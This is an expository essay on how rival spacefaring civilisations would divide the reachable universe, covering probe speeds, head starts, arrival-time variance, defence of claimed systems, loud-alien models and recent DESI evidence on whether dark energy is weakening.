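A group with fewer resources can sometimes win by settling nearby stars first and using their resources for the long trip. Sandberg gives an example with a destination 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for the destination. Group 2 has the other 20%. It can also go straight there, or it can first spread out at 55% of light speed, collecting 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light-year.

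| Strategy | Speed of the long trip | Arrival after |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 goes straight there | 83% of c | 240 years |
| Group 2 goes straight there | 55% of c | 361 years |
| Group 2 gathers resources for about 12 years first | nearly 99% of c | 214 years |

Group 2 can overtake Group 1 only if it gathers resources for at least 7 years and no more than 40. Sandberg points out that Group 1 loses only because it makes a serious strategic mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and then left for the destination with even more resources.

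The example also assumes that Group 2 can use what it finds immediately. Sandberg warns that the strategy may fail if this takes long, and elsewhere he estimates that it would take about 40 years. With that delay, Group 2 would reach the destination after about 254 years and lose. On the same assumptions, Group 2 wins by taking the detour only if the destination is more than about 275 light-years away. For destinations in other galaxies, a 40-year delay hardly matters.

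Energy is unusually scarce in this example, because the speeds imply a fleet as massive as a solar system. Real probes could be far lighter. The 165 billion antimatter probes that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to other galaxies have a combined mass less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's, and dust would limit their speed long before energy did.

Even a group that needs more energy than its home system can supply would not have to go far to collect it. For a fixed number of probes, the energy needed is proportional to γ − 1, and the radius of the region that supplies it grows only with the cube root of that energy. Sandberg calculates that the region needed to reach a γ of 100 million, where the microwave background becomes dangerous, is only 464 times as wide as the region needed to reach a γ of 2. A group that starts out poor can therefore reach the practical speed limit after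 a fairly small local expansion, unless the richer group takes the nearby stars first.

### A lottery at the speed limit

Once both groups' probes travel at the speed limit, extra resources no longer make them faster. A group can then get ahead only if its probe has a lucky trip or its rival's breaks down. Sandberg expects this to encourage launches that will probably fail. The richer group can push the poorer one into such launches while spending its surplus on places it is sure to reach.

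He compares the probes to lottery tickets and gives the chance of winning as R₁/R₂, the ratio of the two groups' resources. That ratio is the odds, not the probability. If each group buys tickets in proportion to its resources, and every ticket is equally likely to win, the first group's chance is

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

A group with 80% of the resources would then win 80% of the galaxies on average. Below the speed limit, and with full information, it would have won all of them.

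Dust produces this sort of lottery even without a sharp speed limit. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, only one unshielded probe in 31 reaches the farthest galaxies in range. A fleet of 40 would have a 27% chance of missing each of those galaxies. Suppose two groups each send 40 probes to every galaxy, and one group's probes are slightly slower. If losses are independent, the faster group misses about 9% of all galaxies. The slower group reaches most of these and ends up with about 7% of the total. Its share doesn't depend on how far behind it is, as long as it arrives before the faster group can send replacements, perhaps from a neighbouring galaxy.

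### How nearly equal the speeds must be

Two groups from different stars have some protection from each other, because each is closer to half of the sky. Let their homes be s light-years apart, and let the slower group have a speed shortfall of δ. Take a galaxy at a distance r that is much larger than s, and let θ be the angle between its direction and the line from the faster group's home to the slower group's. The slower group's trip is then shorter by s cos θ, while its lower speed costs it the equivalent of an extra δr. It arrives first if

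s cos θ > δr.

For directions spread evenly over the sky, cos θ is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. The slower group therefore wins a fraction ½(1 − δr/s) of the galaxies at distance r, and none beyond s/δ. Adding up all the shells out to a radius R gives its share of the whole sphere:

½(1 − ¾ δR/s), if δR is less than s,

⅛ (s/δR)³, if δR is greater than s.

For restarting settlers, both formulas also hold in an expanding universe, with r and R as comoving distances. If settlers coast and their launch speeds differ, the slower group does worse than the formulas give, because its probes also lose speed more quickly and fall further behind.

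If the groups' homes are 10 light-years apart and R is 16 billion light-years, Shulman's shortfall of a trillionth leaves the slower group 49.9% of the galaxies. A shortfall of a billionth leaves it only 3%. If one group travels at 99% of light speed and the other at 99.9%, the slower one gets almost none of them.

The result changes most around δ = s/R, which is 0.6 billionths for these neighbours. If energy alone set their speeds, two groups whose resources differed by 1% would stay below that only once γ exceeded about 4,000, so travelling close to light speed isn't enough by itself. An even split between neighbours therefore depends on something that makes their speeds almost identical, such as a shared engineering limit, or on something that makes their arrival times less predictable.

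### Head starts and escape

A slower group that leaves early from the same place gains in every direction, whereas one with a separate home gains only on its own side. If it leaves τ years earlier, it reaches everything within a distance of cτ/δ first. Its share is

(cτ/δR)³,

up to a maximum of the whole sphere. With a shortfall of a billionth, a ten-year head start wins 24% of the galaxies, eight times as much as living ten light-years away. To beat probes at 99.9% of light speed to every galaxy, probes at 99% would need a head start of about 146 million years.

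Sandberg also considers the choice from the other side. Waiting d years to travel at speed v₂ instead of v₁ gets a group to a distance L sooner if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

Over a billion light-years, increasing a probe's speed by one part in a billion is worth a delay of about a year. A group that waits 1,000 years to launch at 99.9% of the speed of light, instead of 99%, overtakes a rival that left immediately at the lower speed after about 110,000 light-years. The rival gets most of the Milky Way, but the group that waited should reach more distant galaxies first. By the time that group launches, the rival holds the stars within 990 light-years. If the rival develops the better design soon enough, it can launch improved probes from the outermost of these stars, with a head start of almost a thousand light-years.

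If both groups expect better technology, they might both wait until nothing important is left to invent. The richer group would then win the race as before. Sandberg concludes that the poorer group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

A group might also want to get away from the others. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, argue that competing groups in space will most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand as widely as they can. They assume that settlers can turn new resources into more factories, and that this makes both escape and expansion fairly easy for any group of reasonable size. A powerful group might therefore expand mainly to stop others from escaping.

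Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a slower group that leaves early enough can settle beyond a faster pursuer's horizon. Without expansion, the pursuer would eventually catch up. Against a pursuer at very nearly light speed, a restarting fugitive needs a head start of more than 165 million years if it travels 1% slower, but only about 17 years if it travels a billionth slower.

### When arrival times vary

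Random delays help the slower group, just as a separate home does. Suppose two groups start from the same place, and chance makes one probe up to w years earlier or later than the other, with every difference in that range equally likely. The slower group wins a galaxy at distance r with probability ½(1 − δr/cw). This is the earlier formula with cw in place of s, so the slower group's share of the whole sphere can be calculated as before.

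| Speed shortfall | Random differences up to 10 years, or homes 10 light-years apart | Up to 50,000 years | Up to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 49.9% | 50% | 50% |
| One billionth | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| One millionth | Practically nothing | 38% | 49% |
| 0.01% | Practically nothing | 0.0004% | 3% |
| 0.9% (99% against 99.9% of c) | Practically nothing | Practically nothing | 0.000004% |

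Keeping the variation in arrival times to ten years would take remarkable precision. For probes at 99% of light speed, a difference of one part in a million in launch energy changes the arrival time by about 170 years over 10 billion light-years. Steering may add more variation. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Beren, 2026) describes probes that dodge dense clumps of matter and correct their own course. They need to do this because settlers see a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as it was 10 billion years ago, and the probe will take about another 11 billion years to get there, so planners must predict the galaxy's position across 21 billion years.

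The order of launches can matter even more. Beren imagines a programme that sends out trillions of probes over thousands of years. If two groups target the same galaxies in different random orders, each will launch first towards about half of them, often centuries before the other. A speed difference of one part in a billion amounts to ten years over 10 billion light-years, so it would rarely change which group arrives first. With full information, though, the richer group could watch where its rival aims and send its own probes there sooner.

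Sending many probes to the same galaxy makes its settlement more predictable, because only the first arrival counts. Beren expects so many failures that a civilisation would launch 100 or 1,000 probes per galaxy. If 100 survive and their delays are spread evenly over a thousand years, the first will arrive only about ten years after the earliest possible date. A group rich enough to send many more probes than it needs can therefore greatly reduce a slower rival's chance of getting there first by luck.

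### Arriving at a galaxy with billions of stars

The first probe to reach a galaxy still has to reach its stars, so a rival's probe that lands on the other side four days or even a thousand years later will find most of them unclaimed. The two colonies then spread towards each other, and each star goes to whichever gets there first. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the distance between two random landing sites has roughly the same effect as the 50,000 years of random variation in the table. A shortfall of one millionth would then leave the slower group 38% of the stars, even if every probe kept exactly to schedule.

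This protection disappears if one group can arrive everywhere in a galaxy at once. One proposal is a probe that collects matter along the way and turns it into more probes, which fan out into a cone and reach all the galaxy's stars together. The probe that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, by contrast, does nothing for most of its trip and then needs a second stage to spread through its target galaxy. If the swarm reaches a galaxy like the Milky Way 10,000 years after an ordinary probe, the earlier colony can have settled at most a circle 10,000 light-years in radius, about 4% of the galaxy's disc, and the swarm takes the rest.

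The travellers could also continue their research during the trip. At 99% of light speed, a trip of ten billion years lasts only 1.4 billion years for those on board. If they learned how to reach 99.9%, they would pull ahead of probes that left home when they did and stay ahead of faster probes that left later.

Collecting matter at such speeds is very wasteful, though. The matter is almost at rest, and the probe has to bring whatever it keeps up to its own speed. Even if a perfect engine turned the remainder into light and fired it backwards, conservation of energy and momentum would limit the fraction it could keep to

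√((1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)).

This is 7% at 99% of light speed and 2% at 99.9%. Those who proposed the idea expect the discarded matter and energy to be much harder for later settlers to use, which would give the first group to pass through an even bigger advantage.

A probe could also collect very little gas on the way. At today's average density, a probe crossing 10 billion light-years meets only about 40 grams of gas per square metre of its front. To make a 30-gram replicator for each of 250 billion stars, it would need a collector about 1,800 kilometres across, not counting what it would need for braking fuel. The gas is nearly all hydrogen and helium, so the probe would also have to make the heavier elements for its machinery by fusion.

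Settlers could get most of the benefit by stopping at a nearby galaxy, building a probe for every star in the next one, and launching all the probes at once. If the stop takes 40 years, it is far shorter than the tens of thousands of years needed to spread from a single landing site. But each probe needs its own braking rocket, and the settlers still have to reach the first galaxy and build industry there.

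### Can first arrivals keep their claims?

All of these shares depend on the first-arrival rule. Sandberg expects owners to deter invaders by threatening to burn a site's resources, unless the invaders want something other than resources.

That exception may matter a great deal. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post about why an expanding civilisation might conceal itself, led to an argument over scorched-earth tactics. One reader objected that if the aim of a war is to get rid of a future competitor, forcing it to destroy its own resources is a good way to win. Another asked what happens when a defender who threatens to burn everything meets an attacker equally committed to extortion. They would be playing Chicken, where each hopes the other will give way first. On a large scale, some contests might end in surrender and others in destruction.

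Eudaimonians could credibly threaten to burn a site that Locusts would otherwise fill with nothing worthwhile, because the Eudaimonians would gain nothing by surrendering. An attacker who offered to leave them a tenth of the site would put them in a harder position, because burning everything would then destroy something they cared about.

Distance gives the defender a more reliable advantage. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) includes the argument that invasion ships are at a disadvantage because they have to bring their own braking fuel. The first settlers also needed braking fuel, but nobody opposed their landing. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, they could build collectors around a star within about 31 years. A small probe that landed there a century later would face opponents who controlled the star's entire energy output.

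An attacker who only wants to destroy a colony has no need to brake. A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as a 130-megaton bomb. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an online critique, summarises a November 2025 essay in which Beren argued that defenders would still have the advantage. In his scenario, the defenders have dismantled their stars and spread out into billions of moving habitats, and they can easily deflect such projectiles in nearly empty space. The first of the critique's nine objections is to his assumption that a laser with a kilometre-wide aperture could send its beam across 2.5 million light-years without loss. This objection is right for ordinary lasers, because a beam of infrared light with a wavelength of one micron would spread to more than a hundred times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. But this spreading weakens attacks from other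 galaxies at least as much as it weakens the defence.

In another discussion in 2025, one participant gave a personal estimate, not based on a model, of about 80% that defence has the advantage in most respects. In that case, the first settlers could protect a place with a small part of its resources, while an attacker would need far more. The same participant added that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge quickly enough. If so, settlers would have to do without them, and defence would take much more of their resources than the weapons alone.

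Attackers might also be able to set off a destructive chain reaction, for instance by making stars explode or triggering vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same participant thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could cause it. Vacuum decay would normally gain an attacker no territory, so the settlers could lose everything even if the first-arrival rule held.

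### Launching before deciding what to launch

Designing a fast probe may take less time than working out what it should do when it arrives. If so, a group that believes it is in a race has a strong incentive to launch as soon as the design works, with whatever values it has then. It will probably also have spent most of its computing power on engineering. The group could postpone some decisions by sending instructions later, but it would still have to decide whether to launch before making them.

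The people who launch first may also be those with the fewest doubts. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson predicts that a religious cult is more likely than science to drive the first launch, and suggests the launch could happen late this century. Sandberg warns that groups can't enforce agreements once they are far enough apart. If they have no rules by then, or bad ones, they may never be able to fix that.

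The less predictable the arrival times are, the longer a group can think before launching without losing much of its share. If two groups have equally fast probes and one leaves τ years late, the late group wins a share of ½(1 − τ/w), where w is the largest random difference in arrival times. If w is ten years, nine years of thought would reduce its share from 50% to 5%. If w is 50,000 years, it could think for 1,000 years and still win 49%. In that case, a group that expected reflection to make each of its galaxies ten times as valuable would do as well by thinking for 45,000 years and winning 5% as by leaving on time and winning 50%.

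## 2015–2021: Rivals that start in other galaxies

If two civilisations start ten light-years apart, the faster one can get nearly every distant galaxy, even if it is faster by only one part in a billion. But civilisations that start in different galaxies each have an advantage in the territory around them. The size of that territory depends on how many civilisations expand, and on where and when they start.

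Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, borrowed a model from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random places and grow until they fill all of space. In his version, each bubble is the territory of one civilisation. It grows in all directions at a constant speed v relative to the galaxies it passes, as a restarting settler's would. New civilisations appear at a rate α, which he adjusts for how many Earth-like planets are old enough to have produced intelligent life. If settlers use a place as soon as they arrive, the fraction of the universe that is still empty is

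e^(−αv³s),

where s depends only on the age of the universe and the history of planet formation. Speed and numbers matter only through αv³, so doubling everyone's speed fills the universe as fast as having eight times as many civilisations.

In Olson's main example, settlers travel at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to put a region to use. A new civilisation appears about once per billion years in each cube of comoving space 4.6 billion light-years wide. About 88% of the universe would already be full. A civilisation that started now would end up, on average, with the volume of a sphere 420 million light-years in radius, whereas a very early one could expect hundreds of times more.

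The same rule applies when fast and slow civilisations compete. Olson considers fast settlers competing with slow ones that travel at 1% of light speed but are 100,000 times as common. A slow civilisation's average territory is eight millionths the size of a fast one's, but the slow civilisations together would win 44% of the universe if neither type needed time to put a region to use. If two types are equally common and travel at 99% and 99.9% of light speed, the slower type ends up with 49.3%.

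Time spent at each place can matter more than speed. Olson compares settlers who travel at 50% of light speed and need 10 million years to put a region to use with settlers who travel at 52% and need 100 million years. If cosmic expansion is ignored, the faster settlers put a region to use first only if it is more than about 1.2 billion light-years away. They do better if they start early, when there is room for long trips, than if they start late, when most of the space within reach is taken. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also treats the speed of the frontier as depending on both the spacecraft and the time settlers spend collecting energy.

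### Loud aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues simplified Olson's model and tried to estimate its parameters from observations. They call civilisations loud, or "grabby", if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold.

Hanson and colleagues base their model of when civilisations appear on hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that a typical planet would need far longer than its habitable lifetime to complete them. If a planet must pass n such steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ. A similar law holds roughly for whole galaxies, with a power that they estimate at about 6, with a range of 3 to 12. At a power of 6, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64.

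This makes humanity look surprisingly early, because many small stars will shine for trillions of years and most advanced life should appear around them later. The proposed explanation is that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds itself in an empty region, as ours does, must appear before then. The puzzle largely disappears if there were very few hard steps and planets of long-lived stars are rarely habitable.

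*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a universe where settlers fill most regions but not ours fits poorly with the cosmological principle, which assumes that no region is special on large scales. The loud-aliens model explains our empty region as a selection effect, since people like us can appear only where no settlers have arrived yet. Searches of distant galaxies could test the model.

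Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, such a territory would have a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. Our descendants could meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

All settlers in the model travel at the same speed, so it can't show what a slower civilisation would lose. Halving everyone's speed would halve the distances between civilisations but leave the pattern of territories unchanged. In the calculation of final territories, settlers stop when they meet, and the civilisations that start first tend to get the most space. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which also uses three parameters, defends such simple models on the grounds that critics can use one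 doubtful assumption among many to dismiss the whole idea.

### Where the border falls

Suppose two settlers start at the same time, a billion light-years apart, and relaunch often enough to average 99% and 99.9% of light speed. When they meet on the line between their homes, the slower one has covered 0.99/(0.99 + 0.999), or 49.8%, of the distance. The border is only 2.3 million light-years closer to the slower settler's home than the midpoint is. With a head start of about 4.5 million years, the slower settler would reach the midpoint at the same time as the faster one.

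If the slower settler also leaves 100 million years late, its rival covers nearly 100 million light-years before the slower one starts, and the two then split the remaining distance. The delay moves the border by about 50 million light-years, more than 20 times as far as the speed difference did.

The comparison changes for galaxies far from both homes, because the delay from a lower speed grows with distance, while a late start adds the same 100 million years everywhere. The last column of the table uses the share formula for neighbours, on the assumption that nobody else is expanding.

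| Handicap of one settler | Share of the line between the homes | Share of all galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 99% of light speed against 99.9% | 49.8% | about 45% |
| Starts 100 million years late | 45% | about 45% |
| Both | 44.8% | about 40% |

Light speed protects the slower settler here because the homes are far apart compared with the distance left to travel. A billion light-years is about 6% of the radius of the reachable universe, and the speed shortfall is only 0.9%.

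In the universe Hanson and colleagues describe, settlers meet other civilisations long before they reach the most distant galaxies. A settler at 99% of light speed would reach the edge of a typical territory only 2 to 14 million years after one at 99.9%. Starting dates vary far more. The middle half of all starting dates spans six billion years in one of their scenarios (a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light) and 2.6 billion years in another (a power of 12 and three quarters of light speed). Neighbours' dates usually differ by less, because nobody can start in a region already occupied, but even a difference of 100 million years would exceed the delay from travelling more slowly.

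### Inferring speed from an empty sky

Because astronomers have not seen any loud civilisations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that such civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Settlers who expand at a fraction v of light speed fill a fraction v³ of the sphere that their civilisation's light has reached. Only people in the remaining 1 − v³ can see the civilisation before it arrives. That remainder is 87.5% of the sphere at half the speed of light, but 3% at 99%. If expansion were slow and loud civilisations common, their territories should cover large parts of our sky.

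For the same reason, an empty sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding fast. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), Olson expects even a careful search to find nobody. A long delay between arrival and visible activity makes expansion still harder to see. In one of Olson's 2014 scenarios, probes travel at 94% of light speed and settlers need 800 million years to put a region to use. In that scenario, civilisations already fill 98.8% of the universe but are visible from only 2.5% of the part that remains empty.

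The inference also assumes that astronomers would recognise a settled region. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without changing a region's appearance much. Hanson and colleagues accept that in that case current data could not determine the speed of expansion, and they suggest looking for faint circular borders in the sky. Slow expansion also fits an empty sky if civilisations are extremely rare.

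Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a very different estimate of speed from the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers are in our situation. It therefore favours slow expansion, which leaves more empty space for civilisations like ours to appear in. After allowing for the great uncertainty about how common civilisations are, they find that the assumption multiplies the probability of each speed v by 1/v³. Someone who began with equal confidence in maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become about 99.9% sure of the lower one.

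If a complete survey found no civilisations, that would exactly cancel this shift, because the slow scenarios that the self-indication assumption favours also have many civilisations that should have been visible. By their formula, finding none in a survey able to detect only a tenth of the visible civilisations would still reduce the 99.9% to about 88%. They leave open what fraction existing observations would have detected. They also say there are reasons to doubt the assumption, and that progress towards fast spacecraft would count against their prediction.

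Under the assumption, the weights for 99% and 99.9% of light speed differ by less than 3%. But if practical speeds turned out to be around 10% of light speed, the light-speed limit would no longer keep rivals close in speed. A settler at 10% could face one at 20% and, by the cube rule, would end up with one eighth as much territory on average.

### How many rivals to expect

According to Sandberg, settlers need not worry about rivals if civilisations are so thinly spread that they would meet only beyond the reachable universe. He gives the condition as

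λ < (4π/3)/d_h³,

where λ is the density of civilisations and d_h is the radius of the reachable universe. The fraction (4π/3) should be the other way up. One civilisation per reachable universe corresponds to a density of 3/(4πd_h³), whereas the printed limit would allow about 18.

Even the corrected limit doesn't rule out a meeting, because rivals can start up to twice d_h away, and a sphere of that radius has eight times the volume of the reachable universe. If there were one civilisation per reachable universe, each would have eight potential rivals on average and a 0.03% chance of having none. For a civilisation to have a 90% chance of never meeting another, there would have to be fewer than one per 76 reachable universes.

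Nobody knows the density to anything like this precision. Before considering the evidence, Olson and Ord assume that the number of human-level civilisations appearing per billion years in a cube a billion light-years wide is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰. Only an unknown fraction of these would expand. Territories of the size that Hanson and colleagues predict would divide the reachable universe among roughly 1,000 to 400,000 civilisations. This narrower range depends on treating humanity's date as typical of when loud civilisations begin.

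A simple model from 2025 shows how quickly the universe goes from mostly empty to full as civilisations become more common. In it, all civilisations start at the same moment, in random places, and travel at light speed. If there are D civilisations per reachable universe on average, the chance that a galaxy is out of everyone's reach is e^(−D).

| Civilisations per reachable universe | Galaxies nobody can reach | Galaxies only one can reach | Galaxies two or more can reach |
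|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 0.33 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

A single slower settler added to this model, with speed shortfall δ, wins a galaxy at distance r only if no rival starts within r/(1 − δ) of that galaxy. On average, it therefore wins a fraction (1 − δ)³ of the volume it would have won at full speed. A settler that travels 1% slower loses about 3% of its volume, the same fraction as if it were alone, however many distant rivals there are.

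This is an average over random starting places. A settler whose only rival starts a billion light-years away loses about 11% of its share by travelling at 99% instead of 99.9% of light speed. The galaxies that a slower settler loses stay unsettled in a nearly empty universe, but in a crowded one nearly all of them go to other civilisations, so the value lost depends on what those civilisations do with them.

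## How the answer depends on dark energy

Shulman's slower settlers keep almost half the galaxies because dark energy limits how far anyone can travel, and a tiny difference in speed doesn't add up to much within that distance. If dark energy's density never changes, light leaving today can travel at most about 16.7 billion light-years, measured at today's scale. Since 2024, however, astronomers have found signs that dark energy may be weakening, and if it weakened enough, there would be no limit on how far light could travel.

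### When room is finite

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. As the universe expands, the density changes as

a^(−3(1 + w)),

where a is the scale factor. If w is −1, the density stays the same, and dark energy is a cosmological constant. If w is −0.9, the density falls by 19% every time lengths double, and if w is −1.1, it rises by 23%. Matter has almost no pressure, so its density falls to an eighth.

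Because dark energy thins out more slowly than matter, it eventually sets the expansion rate, which is proportional to the square root of the density. From then on, the distance that light covers while the universe doubles in size, measured at today's scale, is

2^((1 + 3w)/2)

times the distance it covered during the doubling before. For a cosmological constant this factor is one half, so the distances add up to a finite total. At w = −1/3 the factor is 1, every doubling adds as much distance as the last, and the total grows for ever. Room is therefore finite only if w stays below −1/3. The same value separates expansion that speeds up from expansion that slows down.

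Heyl (2005), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, found the same threshold for a rocket that accelerates forever at one Earth gravity. If w is −1, the rocket could reach a galaxy that astronomers now see at a redshift of 1.7, meaning the universe has grown 2.7-fold since the light left it. If w is −0.6, the limit is a redshift of 83, far beyond any galaxy yet observed. Heyl's rocket would reach a γ of about 14 billion, 140 times the level at which the microwave background becomes dangerous, but it still could not pass the limit for light, so a better engine would not help.

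The trip would be short for those on board. Kwan, Lewis and James calculate in *The Adventures of the Rocketeer* (2009) that a traveller who never brakes would cover 99% of the maximum distance in about 27 years of ship time. Heyl estimates that a return trip would take about a century.

A traveller who wants to come home, or even to report home on arrival, can go only half as far as one who doesn't. A civilisation that insisted on hearing back from every settlement would have to give up seven eighths of the galaxies it could reach, far more than it would lose by travelling 1% slower.

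### If w never changes

The table shows how far light could travel for several constant values of w. All the figures are calculated from the reach integral, assuming a flat universe with matter at 31.5% of the critical density (the total density that makes space flat) and the same expansion rate today in every row. The last column gives the speed shortfall at which the slower of two groups that start ten light-years apart has its share drop to one eighth.

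| w | Light's reach, in billions of light-years | Volume, compared with w = −1 | Shortfall that leaves a neighbour one eighth, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 16.7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| −0.97 | 17.5 | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| −0.9 | 19.7 | 1.64 | 0.51 |
| −0.6 | 42 | 16 | 0.24 |
| −0.4 | 173 | 1,100 | 0.06 |
| −1/3 or higher | No limit | No limit | None |

If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, w, is −0.9 instead of the −1 of a cosmological constant, settlers can reach 18% farther and the reachable volume is 64% larger. If w is −1.1, the distance falls by 13% and the volume by 35%. Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies would rise to about 33 billion in the first case and fall to about 13 billion in the second.

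For a restarting settler without rivals, the cube law holds whatever w is, so a settler that travels 1% slower still reaches 3% fewer galaxies. A coasting settler falls further behind light if dark energy thins out, because it has to cover more of the distance late in the trip, after it has slowed down. A probe launched at 99% of light speed covers about 65% of the volume that light can reach if w is −1, about 56% if w is −0.9 and about 22% if w is −0.6.

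When the two groups start as neighbours, a larger reachable volume makes the slower group's share more fragile, because the faster group's lead has longer to grow. But once the faster group has pulled clearly ahead, the size of the slower group's sphere depends only on the distance between their homes and the shortfall in speed, not on w. With homes ten light-years apart and a shortfall of one billionth, the sphere is 10 billion light-years across. That is 2.7% of the reachable volume if w is −1, and 1.6% if w is −0.9. The slower group gets the same number of galaxies in both cases, and the faster group gets all the additional ones in the larger volume.

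Dark energy matters least if many distant civilisations are expanding. In the crowded universe that Hanson and colleagues describe, territories fill up long before a slightly different w could change the distances much.

If w were below −1, settlers would also face a loss that the table leaves out. The density of dark energy would grow until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, which is called the Big Rip. With a constant w of −1.1, this would happen in about 116 billion years. Settlers who want to use their resources slowly over trillions of years would therefore lose much more than 35% of what they hoped for.

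If w is constant, measurements allow only a small change in how far light can reach. One combination of data listed in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) gives w = −0.971 ± 0.021. Within that range, light would reach between 1% and 8% farther than it would with a cosmological constant.

### Is dark energy weakening?

The evidence for a changing w comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be separated by about 490 million light-years, at today's scale, than by other distances. Astronomers can use this separation as a ruler. By measuring how large it appears at different distances, they can work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

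To test whether dark energy changes, they usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

Here w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how it changes. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. *DESI 2024 VI* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2024) used the first year of observations, with over 6 million galaxies and quasars. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) used three years of observations, with more than 14 million. Both papers combined these maps with data from the cosmic microwave background and from supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness gives their distance. In both, the best fit had w₀ above −1 and wₐ below zero, which means that dark energy is now thinning out.

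Physicists state the strength of such a result in sigmas (σ). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ mismatch about once in 370 tries. The usual standard for a discovery is 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries.

| Data | DESI and microwave background | With supernovae added |
|---|---|---|
| First year of DESI (2024) | 2.6σ | 2.5σ to 3.9σ |
| Three years of DESI (2025) | 3.1σ | 2.8σ to 4.2σ |
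| Three years of DESI, revised supernova samples (2026) | 3.1σ | 3.2σ to 3.4σ |

The strongest result, 4.2σ, relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey and dropped to 3.2σ when astronomers recalibrated the brightness of those supernovae. A revision of another sample lowered its result from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. The remaining signal is weaker, but more believable because the samples now agree better with each other. According to Lahav and Shah, 3.2σ corresponds to odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy.

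Other results from 2026 also suggest, but do not establish, that dark energy changes over time. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) finds a 2.3σ deviation from a cosmological constant without data from the microwave background, and 3.0σ with it. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds new measurements of distant hydrogen clouds and reports a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy, or 3σ to 3.5σ when DESI, microwave background and supernova data are combined. A compilation of almost 3,000 supernovae, described in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, also departs from a cosmological constant, though in a slightly different direction. However, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) uses more detailed patterns in DESI's first-year map and finds no significant deviation.

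Lahav and Shah set out the cases for a cosmological constant and for changing dark energy. A cosmological constant fits the galaxy maps, the supernovae and the microwave background separately, but with a different density of matter for each. It also conflicts with experiments on neutrinos, particles so light that nobody has measured their masses. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three types add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts, while a cosmological constant combined with the latest data allows at most 0.048. With changing dark energy, the limit rises to 0.129 and the conflict disappears.

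Those who favour a constant point out that w is very close to −1 when astronomers fit a single value, which would be an odd coincidence if it were changing. The formula fitted for a changing w also puts it below −1 in the past. The simplest theories of changing dark energy, which attribute it to a field throughout space whose value slowly changes, don't allow this.

An error in the measured optical depth could also produce the signal. The optical depth describes how much of the microwave background was scattered by electrons freed by the first stars. If it were above 0.07, a cosmological constant would fit better. Data from the Planck satellite give values between 0.052 and 0.063, but analyses that leave out Planck's large-scale data give 0.078, with an uncertainty of 0.013. A different history of the early universe seems a less promising explanation. *Modified recombination or dynamical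 dark energy (or both)?* (2026) lets the time at which the first atoms formed vary, and still finds a preference for changing dark energy.

*An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) adds a statistical objection, arguing that a quoted significance changes its meaning when analysts repeat the same test with every data release. The releases overlap, so they aren't independent confirmations. The paper also cites a model comparison that favours a cosmological constant, but by odds of less than two to one.

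Leading cosmologists disagree about DESI's result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge told him that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at only one in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. Lahav and Shah's verdict is "Not Proven". They expect that three years of supernova data from the Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, could raise the signal to 5σ if the best-fitting values do not change.

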